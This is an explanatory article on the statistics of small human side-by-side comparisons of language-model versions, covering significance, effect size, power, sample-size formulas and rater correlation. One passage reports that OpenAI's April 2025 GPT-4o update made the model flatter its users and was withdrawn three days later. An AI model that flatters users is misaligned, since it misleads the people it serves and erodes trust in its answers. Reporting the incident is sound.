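# Comparing successive versions of a language model with small human evaluations: statistical significance and effect size

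## What a small side-by-side evaluation measures

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers replace their models often, and before each replacement they want to know whether the new version is better than the old one. A computer can mark thousands of maths problems overnight because each has a right answer. Clarity, tact and good teaching are harder to mark, so developers ask people to judge them. In a side-by-side evaluation, a rater sees the outputs of two versions for the same prompt and says which is better.

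Many of these evaluations use only a few raters and a few dozen prompts. The new version often comes out ahead, but by a margin that chance could easily have produced. How a team collected the judgments partly determines what it can conclude from such a result.

### From prompt to verdict

Evaluators first choose prompts, ideally ones that resemble the requests users will make. *LearnLM* (Google's LearnLM team, 2024) describes this stage in unusual detail. The team wanted to know whether a version of Gemini trained for tutoring taught better than the Gemini model it started from and two competitors' models. They asked education companies, schools and Google's own product groups how they hoped to use AI tutors, and used the replies to write 49 scenarios, each with a topic, a learning goal and a type of student for the tester to play.

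Both versions then answer under the same conditions. In the LearnLM study, an expert played the student with one system and then with the other. Both systems received the same instructions, study material and opening message. In a simpler test, each version answers each prompt once, and the team stores the pairs of answers.

Next the team removes the labels and randomises the order, so that a rater who favours whatever comes first does not favour the same version every time. Raters can sometimes still identify a model without its label. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study in which professionals compared finished work such as documents and slide decks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the filenames but warned that style could still reveal the model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself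 by name. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) relied mainly on answers without citations, because a system's choice of sources might reveal the vendor. Two versions from one developer probably resemble each other more than rival products do, but a change in length or tone can still reveal which is which to a rater who knows the old version.

Finally, the rater picks A or B, or marks a preference on a scale. The clinical study used a five-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and the LearnLM study used a seven-point one, with about three experts reviewing each pair of conversations. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech systems for Indian languages, let raters answer "both good" or "both bad" as well as choosing a model. It also locked each rater's overall choice before asking about details,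 to stop raters from rationalising afterwards.

A judgment is decisive if the rater picks a winner, and the win rate is the share of decisive judgments that go to the new version. Ties can be common. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that roughly four in ten votes on task performance end in a tie on HUMAINE, a public leaderboard built from blind conversations with ordinary people. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) drops ties, which leaves a simple count of wins and losses. But the win rate then doesn't show how common ties were, and a 58% win rate is less impressive if half of all raters saw no difference.

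### Why the studies stay small

Expert time is the main constraint. In GDPval, a comparison took over an hour on average, so 50 would take one professional more than a working week. The full design called for nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants scored answers one at a time against a reference answer, and each spent about 60 hours doing so, typically over a month.

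Few teams can pay for a comprehensive human study. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), a study of text generators, called such studies prohibitively expensive. It used nine human evaluators and drew only broad tiers from their ratings. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) collected preferences on 30 pairs of texts, with one rater per pair. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, the only human rating of the model's replies was the first author's blind comparison of two training stages on 30 prompts.

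Release schedules add to the pressure, because a slow, thorough study may describe a product that is no longer in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. By the time the LearnLM team published its comparison, developers had released newer versions of every model in it.

Teams still run small human studies because automatic measures can rank systems differently from human judges. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes two systems that search documents and write answers. One covered more of the points on a marking rubric, but human assessors preferred the other on 13 of 17 topics, a result unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006). On a second batch of 25 topics, the human comparison was inconclusive (p = 0.110). Bhatia reports a similar gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026. They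 scored well on coding and security benchmarks, but the public ranked them 27th, 36th and 38th out of 54.

Another language model can replace the human rater at far lower cost, but its agreement with human raters varies. GDPval's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In the text-generator study, one judge model ranked the systems much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.67), while another's judgments had almost no relation to the human ratings. Many developers therefore use both kinds of rater, which *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes as a fast automatic loop beside a slower human one.

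People can prefer the worse of two models, as OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o suggests. The update made the model flatter its users, yet it had generally looked good in automatic evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Side-by-side preferences are among the measures OpenAI uses in such trials. The case is also often used as a reason to take human testers seriously, because some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

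### Twenty-nine wins out of fifty

Suppose a team shows a few raters answers from the new and old versions of its model and collects 50 judgments, not counting ties. The new version wins 29 of them, a win rate of 58%.

Margins of this size are common. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reported win rates of 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% for the new model against GPT-4o. Anthropic, announcing Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026, said that early users preferred it roughly 70% of the time over its predecessor and 59% of the time over the larger Claude Opus 4.5. Neither announcement gave the number of judgments or a margin of error, so readers cannot tell how precise these figures are.

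The number of judgments matters because 50 judgments are a sample. The true win rate is the share of judgments that the new version would win if the team kept collecting them in the same way forever. Nobody can observe this rate, but statistics offers several ways to reason about it from the sample.

The **null hypothesis** is that the versions do not differ, which would make the true win rate 50% and each decisive judgment like a fair coin toss.

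The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. Fifty tosses of a fair coin split 29 to 21 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 32% of the time, so p = 0.32. The calculation assumes that the two versions are equally good, so the p-value is not the probability that they are.

The **significance threshold** is the p-value, usually 0.05 by convention, below which researchers call a result statistically significant. With 50 decisive judgments, the new version would need at least 33 wins for a p-value below 0.05, and 29 is well below that number.

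An **effect size** measures how large a difference is. Here the natural measure is the win rate or the preference margin (the win rate minus one half), which is 8 percentage points. When raters give scores on a scale, researchers often use Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores.

A **confidence interval** is a range around the estimate. The usual 95% interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For 29 wins in 50, it runs from about 44% to 71%, so the new version could be somewhat worse than the old one or good enough to win more than two-thirds of judgments.

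**Power** is the probability that a study will produce a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. If the true win rate were 58%, a study with 50 decisive judgments would reach significance only about 16% of the time, compared with about 78% if the true win rate were 70%. A study of this size can therefore detect a large improvement fairly reliably but will usually miss a modest one.

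All of these figures are calculated as if the 50 judgments were independent. If one rater supplied ten of them, this assumption is not quite right, and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Whether, how much, and whether it matters

Discussions of such results tend to run three questions together.

The p-value bears only on whether the versions differ. A small p-value is evidence against the assumption that they are equal. A large one means that the data are compatible with that assumption, though they may also be compatible with many others.

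The estimated win rate and its confidence interval show how large the difference between two versions is. A p-value does not, because it depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data. A win rate of 51% from 100,000 independent judgments would be highly significant, while 58% from 50 judgments would not be significant, even though its margin over 50% is eight times as large.

*Is the difference large enough to matter?* The answer depends on what the new version costs to run, what else changed with it, and what the team would do differently if it knew the true difference, so it cannot be calculated from the ratings alone. A team might decide that a win rate below 55% would not justify the trouble of switching. The team has to choose this threshold, its smallest difference that matters, before looking at the data, because afterwards it is too easy to pick one that the result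 happens to exceed. In the running example, the interval extends to both sides of 55%, so this question remains as open as the other two.

### Which raters, prompts and answers

A win rate of 58% describes how a particular set of people judged a particular set of answers and prompts. A release decision nearly always depends on a broader claim, and each generalization, whether to other people, answers or prompts, adds its own uncertainty.

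Raters differ in what they want. In the LearnLM team's *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), educators who played students ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their learning goals, but other experts who read the same conversations ranked Gemini clearly first. One educator wrote that "as a lazy student" they would have loved ChatGPT-4o, but that it was no good at all as a tutor. A result from five engineers in the developer's office may hold for them but not for customers, and collecting more judgments from the same five would not fix this.

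A result can describe either the 50 prompts the team used or all the similar prompts it might have used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool, because people care about the underlying skill. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider confidence intervals, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed set but not beyond it. Treating the prompts as a random draw is also an assumption. Prompts that a developer wrote while fixing the old version's faults are not a fair sample of what users ask, and they will tend to make the new version look better than it is.

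The answers are also a sample. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the ICLR machine-learning conference, criticizes evaluations for often ignoring this and treating models as if they always gave the same output. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from the different answers a model might give to one question, from data noise, which comes from the questions that happened to be in the test.

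A team can reduce prediction noise by sampling several answers per prompt. In Miller's example, answers are scored right or wrong, and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the estimate (the square of its typical error) by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. GDPval took three answers from each model for every task. In a small side-by-side study, each version usually answers each prompt only once, so a rater's preference on a prompt is based on a single sample from each version.

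### A positive difference that misses significance

The team with 29 wins in 50 now has to say something to its colleagues, and two short summaries are tempting.

The new version may still be an improvement even though the test result was non-significant. The interval includes win rates of 65% and 70%, which most developers would be delighted with, and the study had little chance of detecting a true rate of 58%. Concluding that there is no improvement follows the common habit of sorting results into those that pass and those that fail.

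The study also hasn't shown an improvement, even though 58% is more than half, the raters were blind to the labels, and the developers had good reasons to expect progress. Two identical models would produce a split at least this uneven in about a third of such studies, and the interval includes rates at which the new version is worse.

Teams will often face this situation. Lee describes human evaluations as "expensive, slow, and often inconclusive", especially as improvements become incremental. Lee examined 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Each pair had at least 200 decisive judgments, and in six pairs the win rate was within ten points of an even split. Successive versions of one model may well be more closely matched than that. The difficulty also accumulates over several releases. If each of a developer's last four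 versions beat the one before by 29 to 21, a chart of the results would rise at every release, but none of the four wins would be statistically significant.

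## Deciding how many judgments to collect

Fifty judgments were unlikely to settle a comparison as close as 29 to 21, and the team could have worked this out with one line of algebra before collecting any. The harder task is deciding how small an improvement the study must be able to detect, which the algebra can't determine.

### From a margin to a sample size

The true preference margin δ is the true win rate p minus 0.5, so a true win rate of 55% means δ = 0.05. The observed win rate from n independent decisive judgments varies by chance from one study to the next. Its typical error, called the standard error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. When p is fairly near 50%, this is close to 1/(2√n), or about 7 percentage points for 50 judgments.

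A result reaches significance at the 5% level when the observed margin is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because 5% of a normal curve lies further out than that. If the true margin sat exactly on this threshold, about half of all studies would fall short of it. For 80% of studies to clear it, the true margin has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out. So

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) / (2√n)

and, solving for n,

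n = (z for significance + z for power)² / (4δ²)

where the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. For 90% power the 0.84 becomes 1.28, and the formula shrinks to the version Lee recommends, n ≈ 2.63/δ². For 80% power the constant is 1.96, which by coincidence is the same number as the significance threshold.

| True win rate | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power | Chance that 50 judgments give a significant result |
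|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,906 | 6,567 | 4% |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 | 8% |
| 60% | 196 | 263 | 24% |
| 65% | 87 | 117 | 51% |
| 70% | 49 | 66 | 78% |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed, because the formula squares the margin. If the true rate were the 58% that the team observed, the comparison would need 307 judgments for 80% power and 410 for 90%.

The formula is a good approximation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether medical AI judges favour their own answers, gives about 114 observations for detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power, compared with 117 in the table. The last column uses exact probabilities, so it shows 78% power for 50 judgments at a true win rate of 70%, while the formula gives slightly over 80%. The exact power is lower because wins come in whole numbers, which makes the cutoff of 33 wins in 50 a little stricter than the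 5% level requires.

These counts include only decisive judgments, so a team needs extra comparisons to allow for ties. Lee found a median tie rate of 11% among Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive judgments, but 21% among the closely matched ones. At 21%, getting 785 decisive judgments takes about 995 comparisons. At the tie rate of four in ten that Bhatia reported for HUMAINE, it takes about 1,300. The counts also assume that judgments are independent and that the team tests once at the end, rather than stopping early when the result looks good.

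Most researchers aim for 80% power out of habit. *Sample Size Justification*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist Daniël Lakens, points out that this default has no solid justification. Going from 80% to 90% power requires about a third more judgments and halves the chance of missing a real improvement. The extra judgments may be worth collecting if a miss would mean shelving months of training work, but may not be if the team will run another comparison in six weeks anyway.

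### What 50 judgments can detect

Often the budget fixes the number of judgments, and the first equation then gives the minimum detectable effect. For n = 50, δ = 2.80/(2√50), or about 0.20, which corresponds to a true win rate of roughly 70%. That rate falls to 64% with 100 judgments, 60% with 200 and 57% with 400.

With 50 judgments, a version needs 33 wins for a significant result. That is 66%, which *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* would call the critical effect size, the smallest observed result that can reach significance at a given sample size. If the true rate is also 66%, the study will get 33 or more wins only slightly more than half the time. A team that knows only the critical effect size may therefore overestimate its chance of detecting a true rate of 66%.

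A 70% win rate is high for a new version. OpenAI announced win rates of roughly 57% to 63% for GPT-4.5. If those were the true rates, detecting them with 80% power would take about 110 to 420 judgments, and an evaluation with 50 would probably have missed most of them.

### Choosing the smallest difference that matters

Medical statisticians call the δ in such a calculation the target difference. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, written for clinical trials, recommends one that the people with a stake in the result consider important or realistic. A difference can be realistic without being important, as when a developer expects a win rate of 52% from a minor update but doesn't care about a gain that small.

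A win rate is easier to judge when translated into what users would experience. If four in ten comparisons end in a tie, a 55% win rate means that out of 100 comparisons, raters prefer the new version in 33, prefer the old one in 27, and see no difference in 40. The team has to decide whether a net gain of six in 100 justifies a change that users will notice and some will dislike. If the new version costs twice as much to run, it may not, and the team might set its threshold at 60%, which requires 196 judgments instead of 785. If the new version costs the same and nothing else has changed, 52% might be enough to justify switching, but confirming it would take almost 5,000 judgments. Few teams would pay for that, and the money may be better spent checking that the new version has not become worse at something important.

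Trial designers face the same problem, and *New guidance to improve sample size calculations for trials* lists seven methods they use, at least two of which carry over. One is to seek opinions, which here means asking, before any data exist, whoever will decide on the release what win rate would change their mind. Another is to find an anchor, a change whose importance people already understand. A developer could take a past update that customers plainly noticed, compare the versions from before and after it side by side, and use that win rate as a yardstick.

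People often give thin reasons for their thresholds. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) targeted a 25% reduction in a chatbot's persuasiveness and concedes having "no scientific justification for this number", though it did choose the number in advance. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of code review, also fixed its thresholds in its plan, and translated them from odds ratios into percentage points so that readers could judge whether they were sensible. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive AI judges are to the wording of their instructions, disclosed that it set its threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

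Borrowing a standard effect size is risky because a label such as "medium" can hide how large a difference it assumes. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which reports a test of whether people prefer a personalised assistant, justifies its sample of 34 participants by the convention that a Cohen's h of 0.5 is a "medium" effect. (Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions after a transformation that evens out their variances.) Against a 50% baseline, h = 0.5 corresponds to a preference rate of about 74%, which takes only 32 people to detect. The observed rate was 62%, and detecting a true rate of 62% would take about 136 independent judgments. The study could therefore reliably detect only a large preference, and the paper sensibly treats its result as descriptive.

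### How closely matched models are

Lee's paper offers the best available evidence on the margins that occur in side-by-side evaluations. It draws on the 34 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where visitors bring their own prompts, and on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people compare answers to a fixed set of structured prompts.

Most pairs were easy to separate. The median margin on Arena was 0.32, a win rate of 82%, which takes 26 judgments to detect with 90% power. Lee attributes this to selection, since pairs with a clear difference tended to attract more votes. But six pairs (17.6% of the total) had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, which takes about 500 judgments to detect. On MT-Bench, three of 15 pairs were this close, and their median margin of 0.037 takes nearly 1,900 judgments to detect.

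The exact figures deserve little weight because they rest on only six pairs and three pairs. Lee's 95% interval for the tenth percentile of Arena margins runs from 0.057, which would require about 810 judgments, to 0.186, which would require about 76. Lee also found margins of 0.10 or less in 41% of 66 model pairs on a code-generation platform and in 14% of about 5,000 comparisons of generated images. However, those datasets included comparisons with as few as ten judgments, where chance alone moves the win rate by about 16 points. None of these figures comes directly from successive versions of one model, whose margins may be even smaller.

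Can a team get by with fewer judgments if it chooses its prompts cleverly? Lee approaches this through the information in each judgment, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two probability distributions apart. Near an even split, a judgment contributes about 2δ², and the contributions add up. If K is the total, then for any test whatever, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss is at least ½e^(−K). For 50 judgments at a true win rate of 58%, that floor is about 26%. The conventional error rates of 5% and 20% sum to 25%, so no statistical method, however ingenious, could achieve them with this sample. (The floor is a generous one. The ordinary test needs 307 judgments.)

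Lee then lets the margin differ between types of prompt. When the preference is spread thinly over many types, Lee proves that no scheme for allocating judgments does substantially better in the worst case than giving each type its proportional share. If a few types account for most of the difference, a team can gain by screening all the types briefly and spending the rest of its budget on the promising ones. When Lee compared the two approaches on existing votes, screening brought no average gain on Arena data and sometimes lowered power. On MT-Bench it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, though most of the 15 pairs showed no improvement. Whatever the gain in power, screening picks the prompts on which the versions differ most, in either direction, so the final win rate no longer describes the requests users actually make.

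Curated prompts look more promising, though the evidence is weaker than Lee's summary suggests. For model pairs that appeared in both datasets, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench, and Lee argues that MT-Bench's lower variance makes differences easier to detect. But nearly every Arena prompt had a single vote, which makes it impossible to separate real differences between prompts from disagreement between voters, so the ratio may partly reflect how many votes each prompt received. The overall median margin was also smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321). Still, when Lee resampled exactly 50 judgments per pair, MT-Bench comparisons were easier to resolve. A curated set probably helps when it concentrates on what the new version is supposed to do better, but Lee warns against assuming that its margins will carry over to open-ended use.

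### Sizing a study from a pilot

Lee advises starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments and putting the observed margin into the formula. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, so the margin is 0.06 and the formula gives 2.63/0.06², or 731 judgments.

Winning 28 of 50 judgments gives a very imprecise estimate of the new version's true win rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 69%. If the true rate is at the top of that range, about 75 judgments would be enough. At 50%, no number would be enough, and below 50% the new version is worse. Changing a single judgment in the pilot also changes the required number substantially. The formula gives 1,644 judgments for 27 wins (54%) and 411 for 29 wins (58%).

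Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, argues that the sample size of a medical trial should depend on the effect worth finding, whereas a pilot gives some indication of the effect the trial may find. If a team would switch to a new model version only if raters preferred it in at least 55% of judgments, it needs 785 judgments for 80% power, whether its pilot showed 53% or 63%. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial for psychologists, calls pilots "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes.

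Using the pilot to decide whether to go ahead makes things worse. Sim reports simulations by Westlund and Stuart in which researchers proceeded only if the pilot's estimate exceeded a smallest important difference of 0.25 standard deviations. They proceeded after 19% of pilots when the treatment did nothing, and wrongly stopped after 19% of pilots when the true effect was 0.50, twice the threshold. The pilots that pass such a filter also tend to overestimate the effect, so a sample size based on them comes out too small. For example, if the true win rate is 55% but the pilot shows 58%, a team aiming for 90% power will collect 411 judgments and have only about 53% power. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* gives a more extreme example, in which planning around an inflated earlier estimate reduces an intended 80% power to 19%.

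Lee does report some evidence in favor of pilots. Across Arena pairs that each had 50 early votes and eventually at least 200, early and final margins had a rank correlation of 0.93. But those pairs ranged from near-ties to lopsided results, and a pilot can separate those extremes without being able to tell 53% from 60%, which is usually the distinction that matters for two versions of the same model. Lee also describes pilots as a screening tool, and they are reasonable for that purpose. If a pilot yields 45 wins in 50, the team more or less has its answer, while 28 in 50 suggests that a small study will probably not be enough.

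Pilots have other uses. They show how long a judgment takes, how often raters declare a tie, whether the instructions make sense and whether raters can guess which version is which. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* lists similar uses, along with estimating how much outcomes vary and how alike related responses are. The estimate of variation matters when raters give scores, but a preference test hardly needs it, because the win rate determines the variance of a yes-or-no judgment.

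### When raters give scores

Some evaluations ask for a score on each answer instead of a choice between two. If both versions answer the same prompts, the team can subtract one score from the other on each prompt and analyse the differences. Miller gives the sample size for this paired design:

n = (z for significance + z for power)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference in average score that the team wants to detect, and n is the number of prompts. ω² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from prompt to prompt. The two σ² terms measure how much each version's score varies when it answers the same prompt again, and K_A and K_B are how many answers the team samples from each version. The earlier formula for preferences is the special case where each judgment counts as +½ for a win and −½ for a loss, so the average is the preference margin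 and the variance is close to ¼.

Miller's examples are automatic tests with scores between 0 and 1. With ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the answers, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power requires 969 questions. In another example, with 198 questions and realistic randomness, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. A human study can seldom use ten answers per question, because someone has to read them all.

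With one answer per version and one score per answer, the bracketed term reduces to the variance of the score differences. Suppose raters use a five-point scale, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the team wants to detect an average improvement of 0.3 points. It needs 7.85 × 1.2²/0.3², or about 126 prompts. A pilot or an earlier evaluation is a reasonable source for the standard deviation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can understate the variance, and advises adding a margin. If the true standard deviation were 1.5, the team would need about 196 prompts.

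### What earlier surveys of evaluations found

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language processing, in which people had rated a new system against the best existing one. In 69% of the comparisons, the raters saw 100 items or fewer. The most common design used three raters and 100 items. Card and colleagues estimated from several large rating datasets how much raters and items typically vary, then simulated this design thousands of times. Under typical conditions, it had less than 80% power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or almost a full point on a five-point scale. For 34% of the comparisons, the papers left out how many ratings each item received, a detail readers need to check the results.

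The simulation method of Card and colleagues remains useful because it also works for designs that no simple formula fits. The researcher assumes a true difference, simulates thousands of studies with the planned numbers of raters and items, and runs the planned test on each. The share that give a significant result in the right direction is the estimated power. Card and colleagues recommend repeating this for a range of plausible differences, since the true one is unknown. In their simplest example, where 65% of people prefer one system, a study of 100 people has over 80% power and a study of 25 has about 30%.

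In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons of machine translation systems that Microsoft had run over two years. Most were underpowered, even though each had about 1,200 human scores on a scale from 0 to 100. For English to French, the evaluations could reliably detect differences of 3.8 points or more, but the median difference between systems was 1.2. Wei and colleagues used a stricter standard than usual, requiring 95% of comparisons above the threshold to be significant. They calculated that reliable results for even half of the comparisons would take at least twice as many judgments.

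They also checked whether an automatic quality score could lower the cost of evaluation by cancelling some of the noise in human ratings. In two of the three datasets they examined, even a perfect automatic score would have made the budget go only 1.2 to 1.3 times as far. In the third, for English to German, the budget would have gone about four times as far. The method is therefore worth trying, but it may save little.

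Some differences are so small that even a very large number of judgments may not detect them. Detecting a true win rate of 51% takes nearly 20,000 judgments. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* collected over 120,000 to compare Indian-language speech systems, and still found no statistically significant difference between the second- and third-placed systems, which had overall win rates of 57% and 56%. The overall ranking stabilized much sooner, with 100 to 200 raters and about 1,000 sentences.

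### When the budget will not stretch

A team that needs 785 judgments but can collect only 50 may still have good reason to run the study. *Sample Size Justification* accepts limited resources as a legitimate basis for a sample size, provided the researchers work out beforehand what the study could tell them. If the team must choose a version regardless, even weak evidence helps. With a true win rate of 58%, the better version will be ahead after 50 judgments about 84% of the time, whereas a coin toss would pick it 50% of the time. A small study can also be worth running if the team expects to combine the data with later comparisons. If neither reason applies, and only a significant result would change anyone's mind, collecting 50 judgments is probably a waste of the raters' time.

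A comparison with too few judgments is not worth running. Arawjo's software for analysing small evaluations, presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), is set to report no statistics for samples under 15. With 15 decisive judgments, a version needs at least 12 wins for significance, and the study has 80% power only if the true win rate is about 85% or higher.

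Before collecting any judgments, the team should write down its reason for choosing the sample size. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, calls for this justification and the smallest effect the study could detect. In the running example, the team would write that it chose 50 judgments because that was the budget, and that this gives 80% power to detect a true win rate of about 70%.

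## Allowing for raters who judge many prompts

The sample sizes calculated so far assume independent judgments, but the team's 50 judgments might come from five raters who judged ten prompts each. A rater's preferences carry over from prompt to prompt, so one who dislikes long answers will keep voting against a wordier new version. That rater's tenth vote gives the team less information than a first vote from someone new.

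### What 50 judgments from five raters are worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike judgments from the same rater are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. A rater's personal win rate is the share of judgments in which they would favor the new version over an unlimited number of prompts. ρ is the variance of these personal win rates divided by the variance of a single judgment, which is about 0.25 near an even split. A ρ of 0.1 therefore means a variance of 0.025 between raters, or a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If the average win rate is 58%, roughly two-thirds of raters have a personal win rate between 42% and 74%.

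When each rater gives m judgments, the variance of the overall win rate grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the 1 is the judgment's own variance, and each of the rater's m − 1 other judgments adds ρ. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten judgments per rater and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 50 judgments are equivalent to about 26 independent ones. If 50 raters judge once each, m is 1 and the design effect is 1 for any ρ.

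Asking the same raters to judge more prompts helps less and less. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of raters divided by ρ, so five raters with ρ = 0.1 can never provide more information than 50 independent judgments.

| Judgments from each of five raters | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 26 | 18 |
| 20 | 51 | 34 | 21 |
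| 50 | 72 | 42 | 23 |
| 100 | 84 | 46 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 50 | 25 |

To plan a study, a team multiplies the number of independent judgments it needs by the design effect. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power requires 785 independent judgments. If each rater gives ten judgments and ρ is 0.1, the team needs about 1,490 judgments from 149 raters. Having each rater judge more prompts would reduce the number of raters needed, but never below 79.

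Ignoring the correlation also produces false alarms. Two equally good versions would split 50 independent judgments 33 to 17 or more unevenly about 3% of the time. If five raters make the 50 judgments and ρ = 0.1, this happens about 12% of the time, because a couple of raters who strongly favor the same version can produce a split this uneven.

### When every rater judges every prompt

The design effect above covers raters who each see their own prompts. Many teams instead give all the raters the same set. The judgments then overlap in two ways, since those from one rater share that rater's taste and those on one prompt share that prompt's pair of answers. Statisticians call raters and prompts crossed random effects: "crossed" because every rater meets every prompt, and "random" because the team treats both as samples from larger populations. With R raters and P prompts, the variance of the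 observed win rate is

rater variance / R + prompt variance / P + residual variance / (R × P)

The residual is whatever the rater's general leaning and the prompt's general leaning don't explain, such as one rater's reaction to one particular joke.

Suppose the rater variance is 0.025, the prompt variance 0.05 and the residual variance 0.175, which add up to the 0.25 of a single judgment. With five raters and 50 prompts, the three terms are 0.005, 0.001 and 0.0007. Their sum is 0.0067, so the standard error is its square root, about 0.082, or 8 percentage points. Three-quarters of this variance comes from the raters, even though the prompt variance is twice the rater variance, because there are only five raters. Doubling either the prompts or the raters adds 250 judgments, but doubling the prompts cuts the standard error only to 0.076, while doubling the raters cuts it to 0.062.

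| Design | Judgments | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, the same 10 prompts | 50 | 0.116 | 19 |
| 5 raters, 10 different prompts each | 50 | 0.097 | 26 |
| 5 raters, the same 50 prompts | 250 | 0.082 | 37 |
| 5 raters, the same 100 prompts | 500 | 0.076 | 43 |
| 10 raters, the same 50 prompts | 500 | 0.062 | 65 |
| 50 raters, 5 of the 50 prompts each | 250 | 0.047 | 114 |

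The last row uses no more judgments than the third, but spreading them over 50 people triples the effective sample size. A team that treated the third row's 250 judgments as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.032 instead of 0.082, and would find a statistically significant difference between two equally good versions about 45% of the time.

The rater term belongs in the formula only if the team wants to generalize to other raters. If five senior editors will always have the final say on the product's style, the team may care only about those five, in which case it can omit the term.

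### Harsh raters and raters with a preference

In a side-by-side evaluation, the rater variance that matters is variation in how much raters favour one version over the other. A rater's harshness towards both versions does not matter, because each judgment records only which version was better.

Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, give an example in which the two kinds of variation differ greatly in size. They reanalysed an experiment in which 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were words, and responded about 16 milliseconds faster after a related prompt than after an unrelated one. Differences in people's overall speed accounted for 29% of the variance, while differences in the size of the 16-millisecond effect accounted for less than 0.1%. Because everyone responded under both conditions, the differences in overall speed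 cancelled out of the comparison.

The same logic applies when raters score one answer at a time. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from professional translators and used them to simulate thousands of smaller studies. They measured how often every significant difference in one simulated study had the same direction in another study with the same design. For English to German, this happened roughly twice as often when the same rater scored all the systems' translations of a document as when translations were assigned freely. Without this rule, a lenient rater may receive more of one system's translations and raise its score.

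Riley and colleagues also tried rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread. This helped most in studies that had broken the other rules, so they recommend it only weakly. Rescaling can correct for a rater's harshness but not for a preference for one version.

### The limit on power

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that when a study samples both participants and stimuli, enlarging one sample while the other stays fixed generally raises power only to a ceiling, which can be far below 100%. The ceiling depends on the size of the true effect and on the number and variability of whatever stays fixed. With only one kind of random sample, power approaches 100% as the sample grows. The three psychologists first showed that this ceiling exists in 2014.

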